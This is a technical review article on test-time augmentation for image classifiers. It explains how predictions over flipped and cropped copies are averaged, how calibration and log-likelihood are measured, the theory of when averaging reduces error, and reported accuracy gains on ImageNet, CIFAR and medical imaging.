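# Test-time augmentation for image classifiers and its effect on reliability

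## What test-time augmentation is and how its effects are measured

Test-time augmentation is a way of getting a prediction from a trained image classifier. The user makes several altered copies of an image (such as a mirror image or a crop from one corner), runs the classifier on each copy, and combines the outputs into one prediction, rather than running the classifier once on the original. People use the procedure to raise accuracy, to make predictions depend less on how the photograph happens to be framed, and to estimate how uncertain the classifier is. In *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020) attribute its popularity to its ease of use, since it needs no extra data and no change to the model.

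### The procedure

A classifier for C classes produces C raw scores, one per class, which the field calls logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} \exp(z_j)}$$

For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The class with the largest logit always has the largest probability, and that class is the classifier's answer.

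Now take M transformations, t₁ to t_M. The set of them, with their strengths, is the policy. Applying each one to the image x gives M transformed copies, and the frozen network assigns class probabilities to every copy. In the basic version the final prediction is their plain mean:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid t_m(x))$$

One of the transformations is usually "do nothing", so that the original image counts as well.

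Suppose a classifier with three classes assigns a photograph probabilities of 0.45 for cat, 0.50 for dog and 0.05 for fox, so it predicts dog. For the photograph's mirror image, the probabilities are 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and for a crop they are 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. Averaging the three sets gives about 0.53, 0.42 and 0.05, which changes the prediction to cat. This corrects an error if the photograph shows a cat, but introduces one if it shows a dog.

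For the formula to be useful, the transformations should preserve the correct label and the evidence for it. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026), a study of small medical images, states a stronger condition, that the classifier's expected output over the transformed copies should be close to its output on the original image. Taken literally, this would make the procedure pointless, because an average equal to the original prediction could never change an answer.

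### From ten patches to 144 crops

The practice goes back to the network that started the deep-learning boom in image recognition, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described in 2012 in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained it on random patches of 224 × 224 pixels cut from images of 256 × 256, and on mirror images of those patches. At test time they cut five patches from each image, one at each corner and one in the centre, added their mirror images, and averaged the softmax outputs over all ten. This is called ten-crop evaluation, and its usual baseline is the centre crop, a single pass over the middle of the image. A footnote in the paper gives the top-1 error on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, as 37.5% with the ten patches and 39.0% without.

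Competition entries soon used more elaborate augmentation. VGG, a 2014 network from Oxford, combined crops and flips with rescaling. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) describes how GoogLeNet, Google's entry of the same year, used 144 crops of each image. The team resized the image to four scales, took three squares from each, took six views of every square (four corners, the centre, and the whole square shrunk to fit), and added a mirror image of each view (4 × 3 × 6 × 2 = 144). They also averaged over seven separately trained networks, so the winning submission needed 1,008 passes to label one photograph.

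A year later *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced the ResNet family, treated ten-crop testing as the standard way to compare architectures. For its best results it averaged scores over five image sizes, with the shorter side running from 224 to 640 pixels. Readers of old results tables need to know which protocol produced a number, because the paper reports a top-1 error for ResNet-50 of 22.85% with ten-crop testing and 20.74% with averaging over the five sizes. Most papers of the period mentioned test-time augmentation only in passing, and Shanmugam and colleagues found no systematic study among them of what each transformation contributed.

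### Choices and cost

Every user has to settle which transformations to apply, how many copies to make, and how to combine the predictions.

Augmentation policies vary considerably. The "standard" policy of Shanmugam and colleagues produces 30 copies of an image by combining two flips, five crops and three degrees of zoom (none, 4% and 10%). Their expanded policy produces 128 copies and includes changes of intensity and colour. Medical imaging needs other transformations. In *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation*, Le, Paschali and colleagues (2026) altered CT scans in 18 ways, from rotation and shearing to motion blur and undersampling, and had a radiologist check that each remained clinically plausible. Their medium level of undersampling approximates a scan at half the radiation dose.

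Aggregation, the rule that combines many predictions into one, can be a weighted mean instead of a plain one. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024), a project on very fast training for a benchmark of tiny images, uses six copies: the image, two versions shifted diagonally by one pixel, and the mirror images of all three. The unshifted image and its mirror image each get a weight of 0.25, and the four shifted copies get 0.125 each.

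A less visible choice is what to average. Krizhevsky and colleagues averaged probabilities, whereas the baseline that Shanmugam and colleagues label "Mean" averages logits. A third option is to let each copy cast one vote for its top class. Li, Cheng and Gu (2026), in *StableTTA*, point out that the three rules can give three different answers from the same outputs. A made-up case shows how:

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
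|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Copy 2 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Copy 3 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Votes | 0 | 1 | **2** |
| Mean of probabilities | 0.32 | **0.37** | 0.31 |
| Softmax of mean logits | **0.43** | 0.36 | 0.22 |

Fox wins the vote because it narrowly leads on two copies. Dog wins the mean of probabilities because one copy is very confident in it. Averaging logits is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, taking the M-th root and rescaling, so a single probability near zero greatly lowers a class's score. Fox loses under this method because its probability on the third copy is 0.01, and cat wins even though no copy ranked it first. The methods are more likely to disagree in this way when the logits vary more between copies. Li and colleagues report that logit averaging generally works better when all the predictions come from one model.

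Test-time augmentation requires one forward pass per copy. Li and colleagues put a single pass of ResNet-50 at about 4.09 billion floating-point operations, so the 30-copy policy needs roughly 123 billion per image. Memory for the weights does not grow, and a graphics processor can handle many copies in one batch, which reduces the time taken but not the amount of computation. One of the two StableTTA variants avoids most of the extra computation by running the body of the network once and cropping its internal feature map instead of the image. Only the small final layers then have to run again, and in ResNet-50 these account for about 0.002 billion of the 4.09 billion operations.

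### Neighbouring techniques

Augmentation during training uses many of the same flips and crops, but those altered images shape the network's weights, while test-time augmentation begins after the weights are final. The two sets of transformations need not match. The networks in the experiments by Shanmugam and colleagues were trained with only flips and random crops, but some transformations not used in training proved useful at test time.

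A deep ensemble also averages several predictions, but they come from several networks trained independently from different random starting points. An ensemble of ten networks requires ten training runs and ten sets of stored weights, while test-time augmentation with ten copies of an image requires only one of each. Both need ten passes at prediction time. The two methods are easy to combine, as in GoogLeNet's 1,008 passes. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) gives each network in the ensemble its own randomly augmented copy of the image, so the combination needs no more passes than the ensemble alone.

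Readers most often confuse test-time augmentation with test-time adaptation, partly because the literature abbreviates both to TTA. Adaptation uses unlabelled test images to change part of the model, often its batch normalisation layers. These layers subtract a mean from each activation, divide by a standard deviation, and then apply a learned scale and shift. During training, they compute the mean and standard deviation from the current batch of images and keep running averages, which they use at test time. Suppose the stored mean is 4 and the stored standard deviation is 2, so an activation of 6 is normalised to 1. If fog raises typical activations to 8, the layer still subtracts 4, and later layers receive values far from those in training. An adaptation method can replace the stored statistics with ones computed from the foggy images.

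Other adaptation methods adjust weights so as to lower the prediction entropy, which measures how spread out a predicted distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{C} p_k \log p_k$$

With natural logarithms, the undecided prediction of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 has an entropy of 0.86, close to the three-class maximum of 1.10. A prediction of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.11. A low-entropy prediction is confident but may still be wrong.

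Test-time augmentation and test-time adaptation overlap in practice. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) starts as test-time augmentation does, with the original image and randomly blurred, recoloured or shifted copies, and uses agreement among the copies as a sign of how far to trust a prediction. StableTTA is presented as test-time adaptation although it trains nothing. However, one of its variants uses neighbouring images in the batch, most of which show the same class, whereas plain test-time augmentation uses only a single input.

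### Measuring the effect

Accuracy is the share of images for which the classifier's top answer is correct. ImageNet papers often also report top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct class is not among the five classes ranked most likely. Accuracy does not account for confidence, so a correct answer at 0.51 counts the same as one at 0.99.

Two common scores do take notice. Log-likelihood is the average, over test images, of the logarithm of the probability given to the true class, and higher is better. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the ideal answer, which has 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere; lower is better. In the form that Ashukha and colleagues use, with n images and C classes:

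$$\mathrm{LL} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i^* \mid x_i) \qquad \mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{nC}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\big(\mathbb{1}[y_i^*=c]-p(c \mid x_i)\big)^2$$

Some papers leave out the division by C, so Brier scores from different sources may not share a scale. If the photograph in the first example does show a cat, the scores for that one image are:

| | Original only | Mean of three copies |
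|---|---|---|
| Top answer | dog (wrong) | cat (right) |
| Log-likelihood | −0.80 | −0.63 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.131 |

Log-likelihood is harsh on confident mistakes. A true class with a probability of 0.01 contributes −4.6, enough to outweigh a good many sound predictions.

Calibration is a separate matter. A classifier is well calibrated if, among all the images on which its confidence is 80%, it is right about 80% of the time. The expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the predictions into bins by confidence (the probability of the top class), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the images:

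$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_b) - \mathrm{conf}(B_b)\big|$$

For example, a classifier might label 100 images with two levels of confidence. On 60 of them its confidence is 0.90 and it gets 48 right, so its accuracy is 0.80 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. On the other 40 its confidence is 0.60 and it gets 26 right, so its accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE weights each gap by its share of the images, which gives 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

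ECE is easy to interpret, which makes it easy to rely on too much. A useless classifier can have a perfect score. With three equally common classes, a program that ignores the image and always outputs one third for each is right a third of the time at a confidence of one third, so its ECE is zero. ECE also accounts only for the top class, and overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out. Ashukha and colleagues add that ECE is a biased estimate of the true miscalibration and that the bias can differ between models, which makes it less reliable for comparing them, the use people most want it for.

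ECE can also worsen while other scores improve. When Le and colleagues gave equal weight to the predictions for each of their altered CT scans, using a classifier that detects bleeding in the skull, ECE rose from 0.051 to 0.058 while the Brier score improved slightly, from 0.081 to 0.079. Reporting only one of these scores would have suggested harm or benefit, but both changes are smaller than the variation among the three networks they trained, so neither is good evidence of an effect.

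Temperature scaling corrects much miscalibration with little computation. It divides all the logits by one number, T, before the softmax, with T chosen to maximise log-likelihood on labelled validation images. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 0.67 at T = 1 and 0.51 at T = 2. The scaling does not change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. An average of probabilities has no logits of its own, but the logarithms of the averaged probabilities can be used instead.

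Because the temperature can change the log-likelihood so much, Ashukha and colleagues argue that methods should be compared only at their best temperatures, using what they call the calibrated log-likelihood. To compute it without a separate validation set, they split the test set in half at random, fit the temperature on one half, score the other, swap the halves, and average over five such splits. This calibration can change which method scores higher. In their experiments with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, adding test-time augmentation to a deep ensemble raised accuracy but lowered the raw log-likelihood. Once both versions had their best temperature, the augmented ensemble had the higher log-likelihood.

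Calibrated log-likelihood is the fairest of these scores for ranking methods, but it does not isolate calibration. Its correlation with accuracy was above 0.95 across the ensembles in the same study, so a gain may only reflect more correct answers. It is also computed after fitting a temperature, which some users cannot do. A hospital that buys a closed system and has no labelled scans of its own has to use the system's probabilities without adjustment, so the uncorrected scores are more relevant to it.

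## Why averaging over transformed copies can reduce error

Three arguments support averaging over transformed copies, based on the variance of the predictions, the shape of the loss function and the symmetry of the data. Each makes assumptions that image classifiers only partly meet.

### Variance

Suppose the prediction for each copy equals the right answer plus an error. The errors have mean zero and variance σ², and any two of them have the same correlation, ρ. The variance of the sum of M errors then consists of M variances and M(M − 1) covariances, each covariance being ρσ². Dividing by M² gives the variance of the mean:

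$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean}) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

With σ² = 0.04 and ρ = 0.7, the variance falls as follows:

| Copies | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 128 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.0400 | 0.0340 | 0.0304 | 0.0292 | 0.0284 | 0.0281 | 0.0280 |

The error on each copy has a part shared by all the copies, with variance 0.028, and a part specific to that copy, with variance 0.012. Averaging reduces only the copy-specific part. Two copies achieve half of the possible reduction in variance and ten achieve 90%, so going from 30 copies to 128 lowers it very little further.

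If the errors were uncorrelated, averaging ten copies would cut the variance to 0.004. Kimura (2024), in *Understanding Test-Time Augmentation*, proves that if the errors have mean zero and are uncorrelated, the squared error of the average is 1/M of the average squared error of the M copies. *Q-PART* (2025), a method for estimating how much blood a child's heart pumps with each beat, has a theorem that makes the same two assumptions.

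Neither assumption is realistic for copies of one photograph. The same weights process every copy, and the copies share most of their pixels. If a network has learned to associate snow with wolves, it will mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf in the original, the mirror image and most of the crops. Kimura acknowledges that the correlations "will be very high" for this reason. The networks in a deep ensemble have separate weights, so they are more likely to make different mistakes.

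Adding a redundant copy can increase the variance of the average. *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) gives the example of two independent predictions, each with variance σ², and a third that duplicates the first. The mean of the first two has a variance of σ²/2, but the mean of all three has a variance of 5σ²/9, because it counts the first prediction's error twice.

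### Convexity and what it leaves out

The next argument needs no assumption about correlation. Log-loss (log-likelihood with its sign reversed) and squared error are both convex functions of the prediction, which means that a straight line between two points on the curve never passes below the curve. For any convex loss ℓ, Jensen's inequality then guarantees that

$$\ell\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right) \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ell(p_m)$$

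The loss of the averaged prediction is at most the average loss over the copies. This holds for every image, however bad the network.

The trouble is that nobody deploying a classifier has to choose a copy at random. The alternative to test-time augmentation is one pass over the original image, and the inequality does not mention the loss on that image. The photograph from the previous section, which a network took for a dog until averaging changed the answer to cat, shows the difference. These are its log-losses, counting the original as one of the three copies:

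| True class | Original alone | Average over the three copies | Averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Dog | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Jensen's inequality holds in both rows, but if the photograph shows a dog, averaging raises the loss from 0.69 to 0.88 because the network assigned "dog" a lower probability for the mirror image and the crop than for the original.

Mattei and Garreau prove a stronger result that has the same limitation. Under a convex loss, adding a member to an ensemble never increases the expected loss if the predictions are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Random draws from a policy satisfy this condition. The original image followed by distorted copies does not, since the first prediction is probably the best. Shuffling the list restores exchangeability, but then the baseline is again a random copy.

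Bai, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?*, make the comparison with the original directly. They consider two classes, labelled −1 and 1, and average the answer for the original with the answer for one copy, scoring the result by a quarter of its squared error. In terms of error rates, their formula becomes

$$\text{change in risk} = \frac{e_{\text{copy}} - e_{\text{orig}}}{2} - \frac{d}{4}$$

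where *d* is the share of images on which the two answers differ. Suppose the network is wrong on 20% of originals and 24% of copies. If the answers differ on 10% of images, the risk falls by 0.005, and if they differ on 6%, it rises by 0.005. Disagreement has to be more than twice the loss in accuracy for averaging to pay.

Even this result makes averaging look better than an accuracy score would. When the two answers differ, their average is zero, which the formula counts as a quarter of an error. A user who settles these cases by tossing a coin will be wrong half the time, so the overall error rate becomes the average of 20% and 24%. That is 22%, which is worse than using the original alone. Averaging can improve accuracy only if the more confident prediction outweighs the other, or if there are more than two copies.

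### Kimura's theory

Kimura's paper is the most direct attempt at a theory of test-time augmentation. It covers squared error for a single numerical output, so its results carry over naturally to the Brier score but not to accuracy.

Kimura's opening theorem is the convexity argument for squared error. The paper describes it as a comparison with "the average error of an original model", but the right-hand side is the average error over the copies. The theorem requires the policy to include the unaltered image, but that image is only one item in the average, so the bound is still not the original model's error.

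A further result expresses the error of a weighted average through a matrix Γ. The entry Γᵢⱼ is the expected product of the errors on copies *i* and *j*, and the diagonal holds each copy's own squared error. With weights *w* that add up to one,

$$\text{error} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_i w_j \Gamma_{ij}, \qquad w_i^{*} = \frac{\sum_j (\Gamma^{-1})_{ij}}{\sum_k\sum_j (\Gamma^{-1})_{kj}}$$

where *w*\* are the best weights. Take an original with a squared error of 0.04, a copy with 0.08, and an expected product of 0.05. The plain mean has an error of 0.055. That is below the average of 0.06, as the opening theorem promises, and well above the 0.04 of the original. The formula for the best weights gives 1.5 to the original and −0.5 to the copy. Kimura's definition rules out negative weights, but the derivation does not enforce the rule. With it in force, the best choice here is to ignore the copy.

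The formula also requires an invertible Γ. Kimura notes that high correlation makes Γ singular or nearly singular, and small errors in estimating its entries then produce large errors in the weights. Practical methods learn the weights from labelled images in other ways, which a later section covers.

Kimura also examines when a transformation can be removed without increasing the error. In 100 trials with randomly generated values instead of a real Γ, this was possible about 38% of the time at a correlation of 0.33 and 49% at 0.99. The simulation used no images or networks, so it shows only that redundancy is easy to produce.

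The most useful part of the paper is a decomposition that Krogh and Vedelsby introduced for ensembles in the 1990s:

$$\text{error of the average} = \text{average error} - \text{ambiguity}$$

Ambiguity is the average squared distance between the individual predictions and their mean. (Kimura's closing proposition puts a plus sign before this term, but the derivation gives a minus.) If the photograph above shows a cat, the three probabilities for cat are 0.45, 0.60 and 0.55. Their average squared error is 0.2217, the ambiguity is 0.0039, and the squared error of the mean is 0.2178. The original alone has a squared error of 0.3025. Ambiguity accounts for only 0.0039 of the improvement, and the rest comes from the classifier's smaller errors on the mirror image and the crop. Stronger transformations would raise the ambiguity, but they usually raise the average error as well.

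Kimura concludes that the transformations used at test time should also be used in training. The supporting lemma describes what happens as the training set grows without limit, and it does not contradict Shanmugam and colleagues' finding that transformations not used in training can help.

### Symmetry

If the transformations form a group and the data are symmetric under them, the convexity argument also shows that averaging over copies does at least as well, on average, as predicting from the original image alone. Transformations form a group when applying two in succession gives another member of the set and each can be undone. The four quarter turns of a square image are a group, and so is the pair "do nothing" and "mirror". The data are symmetric when an image with a given label is exactly as common as each of its transformed versions with that label. Across the whole population, the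 copies then have the same distribution as the originals, so the average loss over copies equals the average loss over originals. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss of the averaged prediction is no higher.

Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, prove this for any convex loss. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, show where the improvement comes from. They call the set of all transformed versions of an image its orbit, and they split the variance of any function of the image in two:

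$$\mathrm{Cov}\,f(X) = \mathrm{Cov}\,\bar f(X) + \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathrm{Cov}_g\, f(gX)$$

Here *f̄* is the average of *f* over the orbit, and *g* is a random member of the group. The last term is the variation of *f* within orbits. If the symmetry is exact, an image's position within its orbit carries no information about the label, so this variation is noise. Averaging removes it without changing the mean.

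Whether averaging over mirror images reduces error can depend on how often each orientation occurs. For example, a network might give the true class a probability of 0.9 when an object faces left and 0.6 when it faces right. Averaging the predictions for each image and its mirror image gives 0.75 for both orientations. If the orientations are equally common, this reduces the average log-loss from 0.31 to 0.29. If 95% of the objects face left, it raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.29.

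In *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) calculate exactly how much averaging reduces squared error. They write the network as an invariant part, which is its average over all transformed copies of an image, plus a remainder that averages to zero over those copies. If the data and target are symmetric, the reduction equals the mean square of the remainder. In the example the remainder is +0.15 or −0.15, so the reduction is 0.0225. A perfectly invariant network gives the same prediction for every copy, so it has no remainder and averaging does not reduce its error.

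Much of ordinary practice does not meet these conditions. A crop discards pixels and cannot be undone, so crops do not form a group. In the 30-copy policy of Shanmugam and colleagues, only the flips fit the theory neatly. Real data are also seldom exactly symmetric. Chen and colleagues extend their analysis to approximate symmetry, where averaging still lowers the variance but adds a bias that depends on the distance between the distributions of original and transformed data.

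Averaging over transformed copies can increase error even when the transformations leave the correct answer unchanged. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, analyse this for linear regression when the transformations change the distribution of the inputs. Suppose two features have equal variance and a correlation of 0.95, only the first affects the answer, and the transformation reverses the sign of the second. Their formula then gives the averaged model about five times the error of the plain one. The plain model has errors in both weights, but they largely cancel. Averaging removes the second feature's contribution, so it no longer offsets the error in the first weight.

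The same paper gives a practical way to check for symmetry by training a second classifier to tell original data from randomly transformed data. If the symmetry is exact, this classifier cannot exceed 50% accuracy. For quarter turns of the handwritten digits in MNIST, its accuracy came close to the theoretical maximum of 87.5%, because digits have a right way up, which also distinguishes a 6 from a 9.

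### How far real networks are from invariance

Averaging over transformed copies can help only if the transformations change the network's predictions. Even small shifts can change the predictions of convolutional networks, although these networks apply the same filters everywhere and usually see shifted crops in training. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested several of that period's standard networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Moving the edge of a crop by one pixel changed the top answer for 5% to 14% of images, depending on the network. When they instead shrank each photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the top answer changed for up to about 30% of images.

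They give two causes. The first is that most networks repeatedly discard positions in their feature maps, for example by keeping every second one. A detector that responds only when a feature is exactly centred will then fire if the feature falls on an even pixel and miss it on an odd one. In one network, these steps together shrank the feature maps 60-fold in each direction, so exact invariance could be expected for only one shift in 3,600. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports an MNIST experiment with the same pattern, in which accuracy recovers when the shift is a multiple of the pooling step and drops in between.

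The other cause is that a network trained on shifted images learns invariance only for images like those in the training set. Lyle and colleagues found that as a network trained on rotated digits became more consistent on digits, it became less consistent on rotated pictures of clothing. They therefore recommend averaging at test time even for networks trained with augmentation.

Newer models are steadier but still not invariant. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, moved the crop window across 1,000 ImageNet images and recorded how often the predicted class stayed the same:

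| Model | Random 1-pixel shift | Worst 1-pixel shift | Random shift, up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5% | 86.5% | 91.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 94.4% | 85.4% | 90.5% |
| DINOv2 | 97.6% | 93.5% | 95.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.9% | 94.4% | 96.3% |

OpenCLIP was no steadier than ResNet-50, despite being trained on about two billion captioned images. Transformers have the problem too. In *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), a standard vision transformer's prediction stayed the same under 91.4% of random whole-pixel shifts, in which pixels pushed off one side reappeared on the other. A redesigned version's prediction stayed the same under 99.5%, so averaging over such shifts could barely improve it. Its accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 82.0% for the standard model.

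Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, show similar instability. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that at least one small shift, padding or crop changed the answer for 16% to 17% of images. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) finds that such models handle rotation and rescaling much better in photographs than in sketches or unfamiliar scripts, which fits the explanation Azulay and Weiss gave for older networks.

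These figures show that there is variation for averaging to remove, but not that removing it reduces error, since a changed prediction may be a correction or a new mistake.

### What more copies converge to

For one image and one fixed network, random draws from the policy are independent, and their mean converges to the expected prediction under the policy. The difference between that expected prediction and the truth is the bias, which more copies do not reduce. This error is fixed for each image but varies between images, and across many images it produces the floor of 0.028 in the variance example.

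With two classes, if a random transformed copy of an image is classified correctly 60% of the time, a majority vote over 11 copies is correct about 75% of the time, and a vote over 101 copies about 98%. If a random copy is classified correctly only 40% of the time, the same votes are correct about 25% and 2% of the time.

Mattei and Garreau prove a general version of this for classification error. Under some technical conditions, large ensembles keep improving as they grow on cases where the limiting prediction is right, and keep getting worse on cases where it is wrong. They illustrate this with a network that distinguishes melanoma from benign skin lesions, varying its predictions by randomly deactivating units instead of transforming images. As the ensemble grew, accuracy rose on the first kind of case and fell on the second, with no clear trend overall. Log-loss fell on both, because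 averaging also made confident mistakes less extreme. Log-loss may therefore improve with every added copy even when accuracy does not, and on images where the transformation policy misleads the network, only different transformations or different weights will help.

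## How much accuracy it adds on ImageNet and smaller benchmarks

Averaging over transformed copies usually raises accuracy on ImageNet, by 0.3 to almost 3 percentage points. The larger gains come mostly from networks trained with 2010s methods, and the smallest from those trained with newer ones.

### Thirty copies of each image

Shanmugam and colleagues tested test-time augmentation on four ImageNet networks. They resized each test image to make its shorter side 256 pixels, kept the central 256 × 256 square, and averaged the logits over their standard policy of 30 flipped, cropped and zoomed copies. They repeated this with their expanded policy of 128 copies, which also varies properties such as contrast and brightness.

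| Network | One pass | Mean of 30 copies | Gain (points) | Gain with 128 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.37% | 71.02% | 1.65 | 0.49 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.78% | 76.91% | 1.13 | 0.34 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.38% | 72.69% | 1.31 | 0.66 |
| Inception-v3 | 69.66% | 72.45% | 2.79 | 1.34 |

In the 30-copy experiment, the standard deviation of accuracy across random subsamples of the test images was at most 0.13 points, so the gains are much larger than sampling noise. The 128 copies took four times as much compute and raised accuracy by half as much or less, so the kind of transformation matters more here than the number of copies.

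Inception-v3's gain is probably inflated. The network was designed for 299 × 299 images, and at 256 × 256 its one-pass accuracy was lower than that of MobileNetV2, a much smaller network made for phones. The unsuitable input size probably lowered its accuracy, which averaging then partly restored, but this is an inference because the experiment has no run at 299 pixels for comparison. The other three baselines look sound, since each is within half a point of the figure that Li and colleagues list for the standard PyTorch weights. For those three networks, averaging 30 copies adds between 1.1 and 1.7 points.

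### Corrected and corrupted predictions

These are net gains. Averaging corrects many predictions but also makes many correct ones wrong. Shanmugam and colleagues found that, for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a little over a third of the label changes from averaging were wrong.

The exact counts appear only in a chart, but the net gain allows a rough estimate. If 35% of the changes turned a right answer into a wrong one and the other 65% turned a wrong answer into a right one, a net gain of 1.65 points means that averaging corrected about 360 predictions in every 10,000 images and introduced about 190 errors. Many of the new errors arise because crops favour small or off-centre objects.

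The corrupted predictions matter to anyone who has already tested a classifier on particular images, because it will now get wrong some images it used to classify correctly, even though overall accuracy goes up.

### How quickly the gain levels off

*Greedy Policy Search* (Molchanov, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2020) mainly presents a method for learning a policy, but it also compares different numbers of copies on the same networks. It reports plain averages over ten-crop and over random copies that vary in scale, position and mirroring. EfficientNet is a family of convolutional networks in which B5 is larger than B2.

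| Network | Centre crop | Ten-crop | 5 random copies | 10 random copies | 20 random copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.21% | 80.07% | 79.82% | 80.32% | 80.63% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 80.43% | 81.65% | 81.22% | 81.85% | 82.04% |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.78% | 84.28% | 84.08% | 84.33% | 84.54% |

For ResNet-50, the first five random copies add 0.61 points, the next five add 0.50, and the next ten add only 0.31. Ashukha and colleagues saw the same levelling off with a more standard ResNet-50, where ten random copies cut the error by 2.26 points and another forty cut it by a further 0.54.

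Mirroring adds very little to ten-crop. ResNet-50 reached 80.00% accuracy with the five unmirrored crops, and adding their mirror images raised this by only 0.07 points while doubling the number of passes. For EfficientNet-B5, the gain was 0.02 points. On all three networks, five fixed crops gave more than half the gain of 20 random copies. They also beat five random copies, probably because the fixed set always includes the centre crop.

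### Stronger and newer networks

Shanmugam and colleagues observed that plain averaging helps less as networks get larger. The EfficientNets fit this pattern, since averaging over 20 random copies added 1.61 points to B2's accuracy and 0.76 to B5's. The gain shrinks partly because a better network has fewer errors left to correct, but averaging also removed a smaller share of B5's errors, about 5% compared with 8% for B2.

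Size is a poor guide on its own, however. Four papers report results for the same architecture, ResNet-50, and the gains differ widely:

| Source | One pass | Copies | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashukha and colleagues | 76.14% | 10 | 2.26 |
| Shanmugam and colleagues | 75.78% | 30 | 1.13 |
| Molchanov and colleagues | 79.21% | 20 | 1.42 |
| Li and colleagues | 80.86% | 32 | 0.33 |

The largest gain came with the fewest copies. Ashukha and colleagues made their copies with the same severe random crops they had used to train the network. Li and colleagues used weights from a much newer training recipe, and their crops were mostly small shifts. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

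Measurements on vision transformers are scarce. *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026) notes that most earlier work asks whether test-time augmentation helps one model on one task, without comparing modern families of networks. In one of the few ImageNet measurements, Li and colleagues raised the accuracy of ViT-B/16, a 2020 transformer, from 81.07% to 81.45% by averaging its probabilities over 32 randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image.

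The gain is 188 more correct answers on 50,000 images. It is probably real, because the standard error of the difference would be only about 0.1 points even if averaging had changed whether the answer was right on 5% of the images. But it is very small for 32 passes. Flips alone gave no gain (81.02%), so the improvement came from the crops.

Weak networks do not always gain more, either. In the same experiment, the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 design, fell from 56.52% to 56.32% with flips and crops combined, although flips alone raised it to 57.32%. Random flipping can produce only two different images, so two passes would have been enough for that improvement.

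I have found no comparable measurements for the largest transformers of 2025 and 2026.

### Smaller benchmarks and applied work

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of 32 × 32 pixel images with 10 and 100 classes. Molchanov and colleagues averaged over 100 random crops and flips on three networks:

| Network | CIFAR-10, one pass | Gain (points) | CIFAR-100, one pass | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
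| VGG | 96.86% | 0.37 | 78.07% | 3.23 |
| PreResNet-110 | 97.17% | 0.44 | 81.67% | 1.54 |
| WideResNet | 98.04% | 0.41 | 84.06% | 1.47 |

The gains on CIFAR-10 are small in percentage points because these networks make few errors, but averaging removed between 12% and 21% of those errors, a larger share than on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the gains in percentage points match or exceed those on ImageNet.

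Shanmugam and colleagues found smaller improvements on Flowers-102, where 30 copies added 0.2 to 0.8 points. Across their four datasets, the gain rose with the number of training examples per class (correlation 0.95). They suggest that a network needs many examples to learn the invariances that averaging can then exploit. Four datasets are weak evidence for this, especially since the networks and image sizes also differed.

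Applied studies often report gains too small to confirm with their test sets. In *Exploiting Test-Time Augmentation in Federated Learning for Brain Tumor MRI Classification*, Melo, Moreira and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks to classify brain scans as showing one of three tumour types or no tumour. Averaging predictions over ten copies of each scan raised accuracy from 96.50% to 96.74% on minimally processed scans and from 96.49% to 97.11% on filtered ones.

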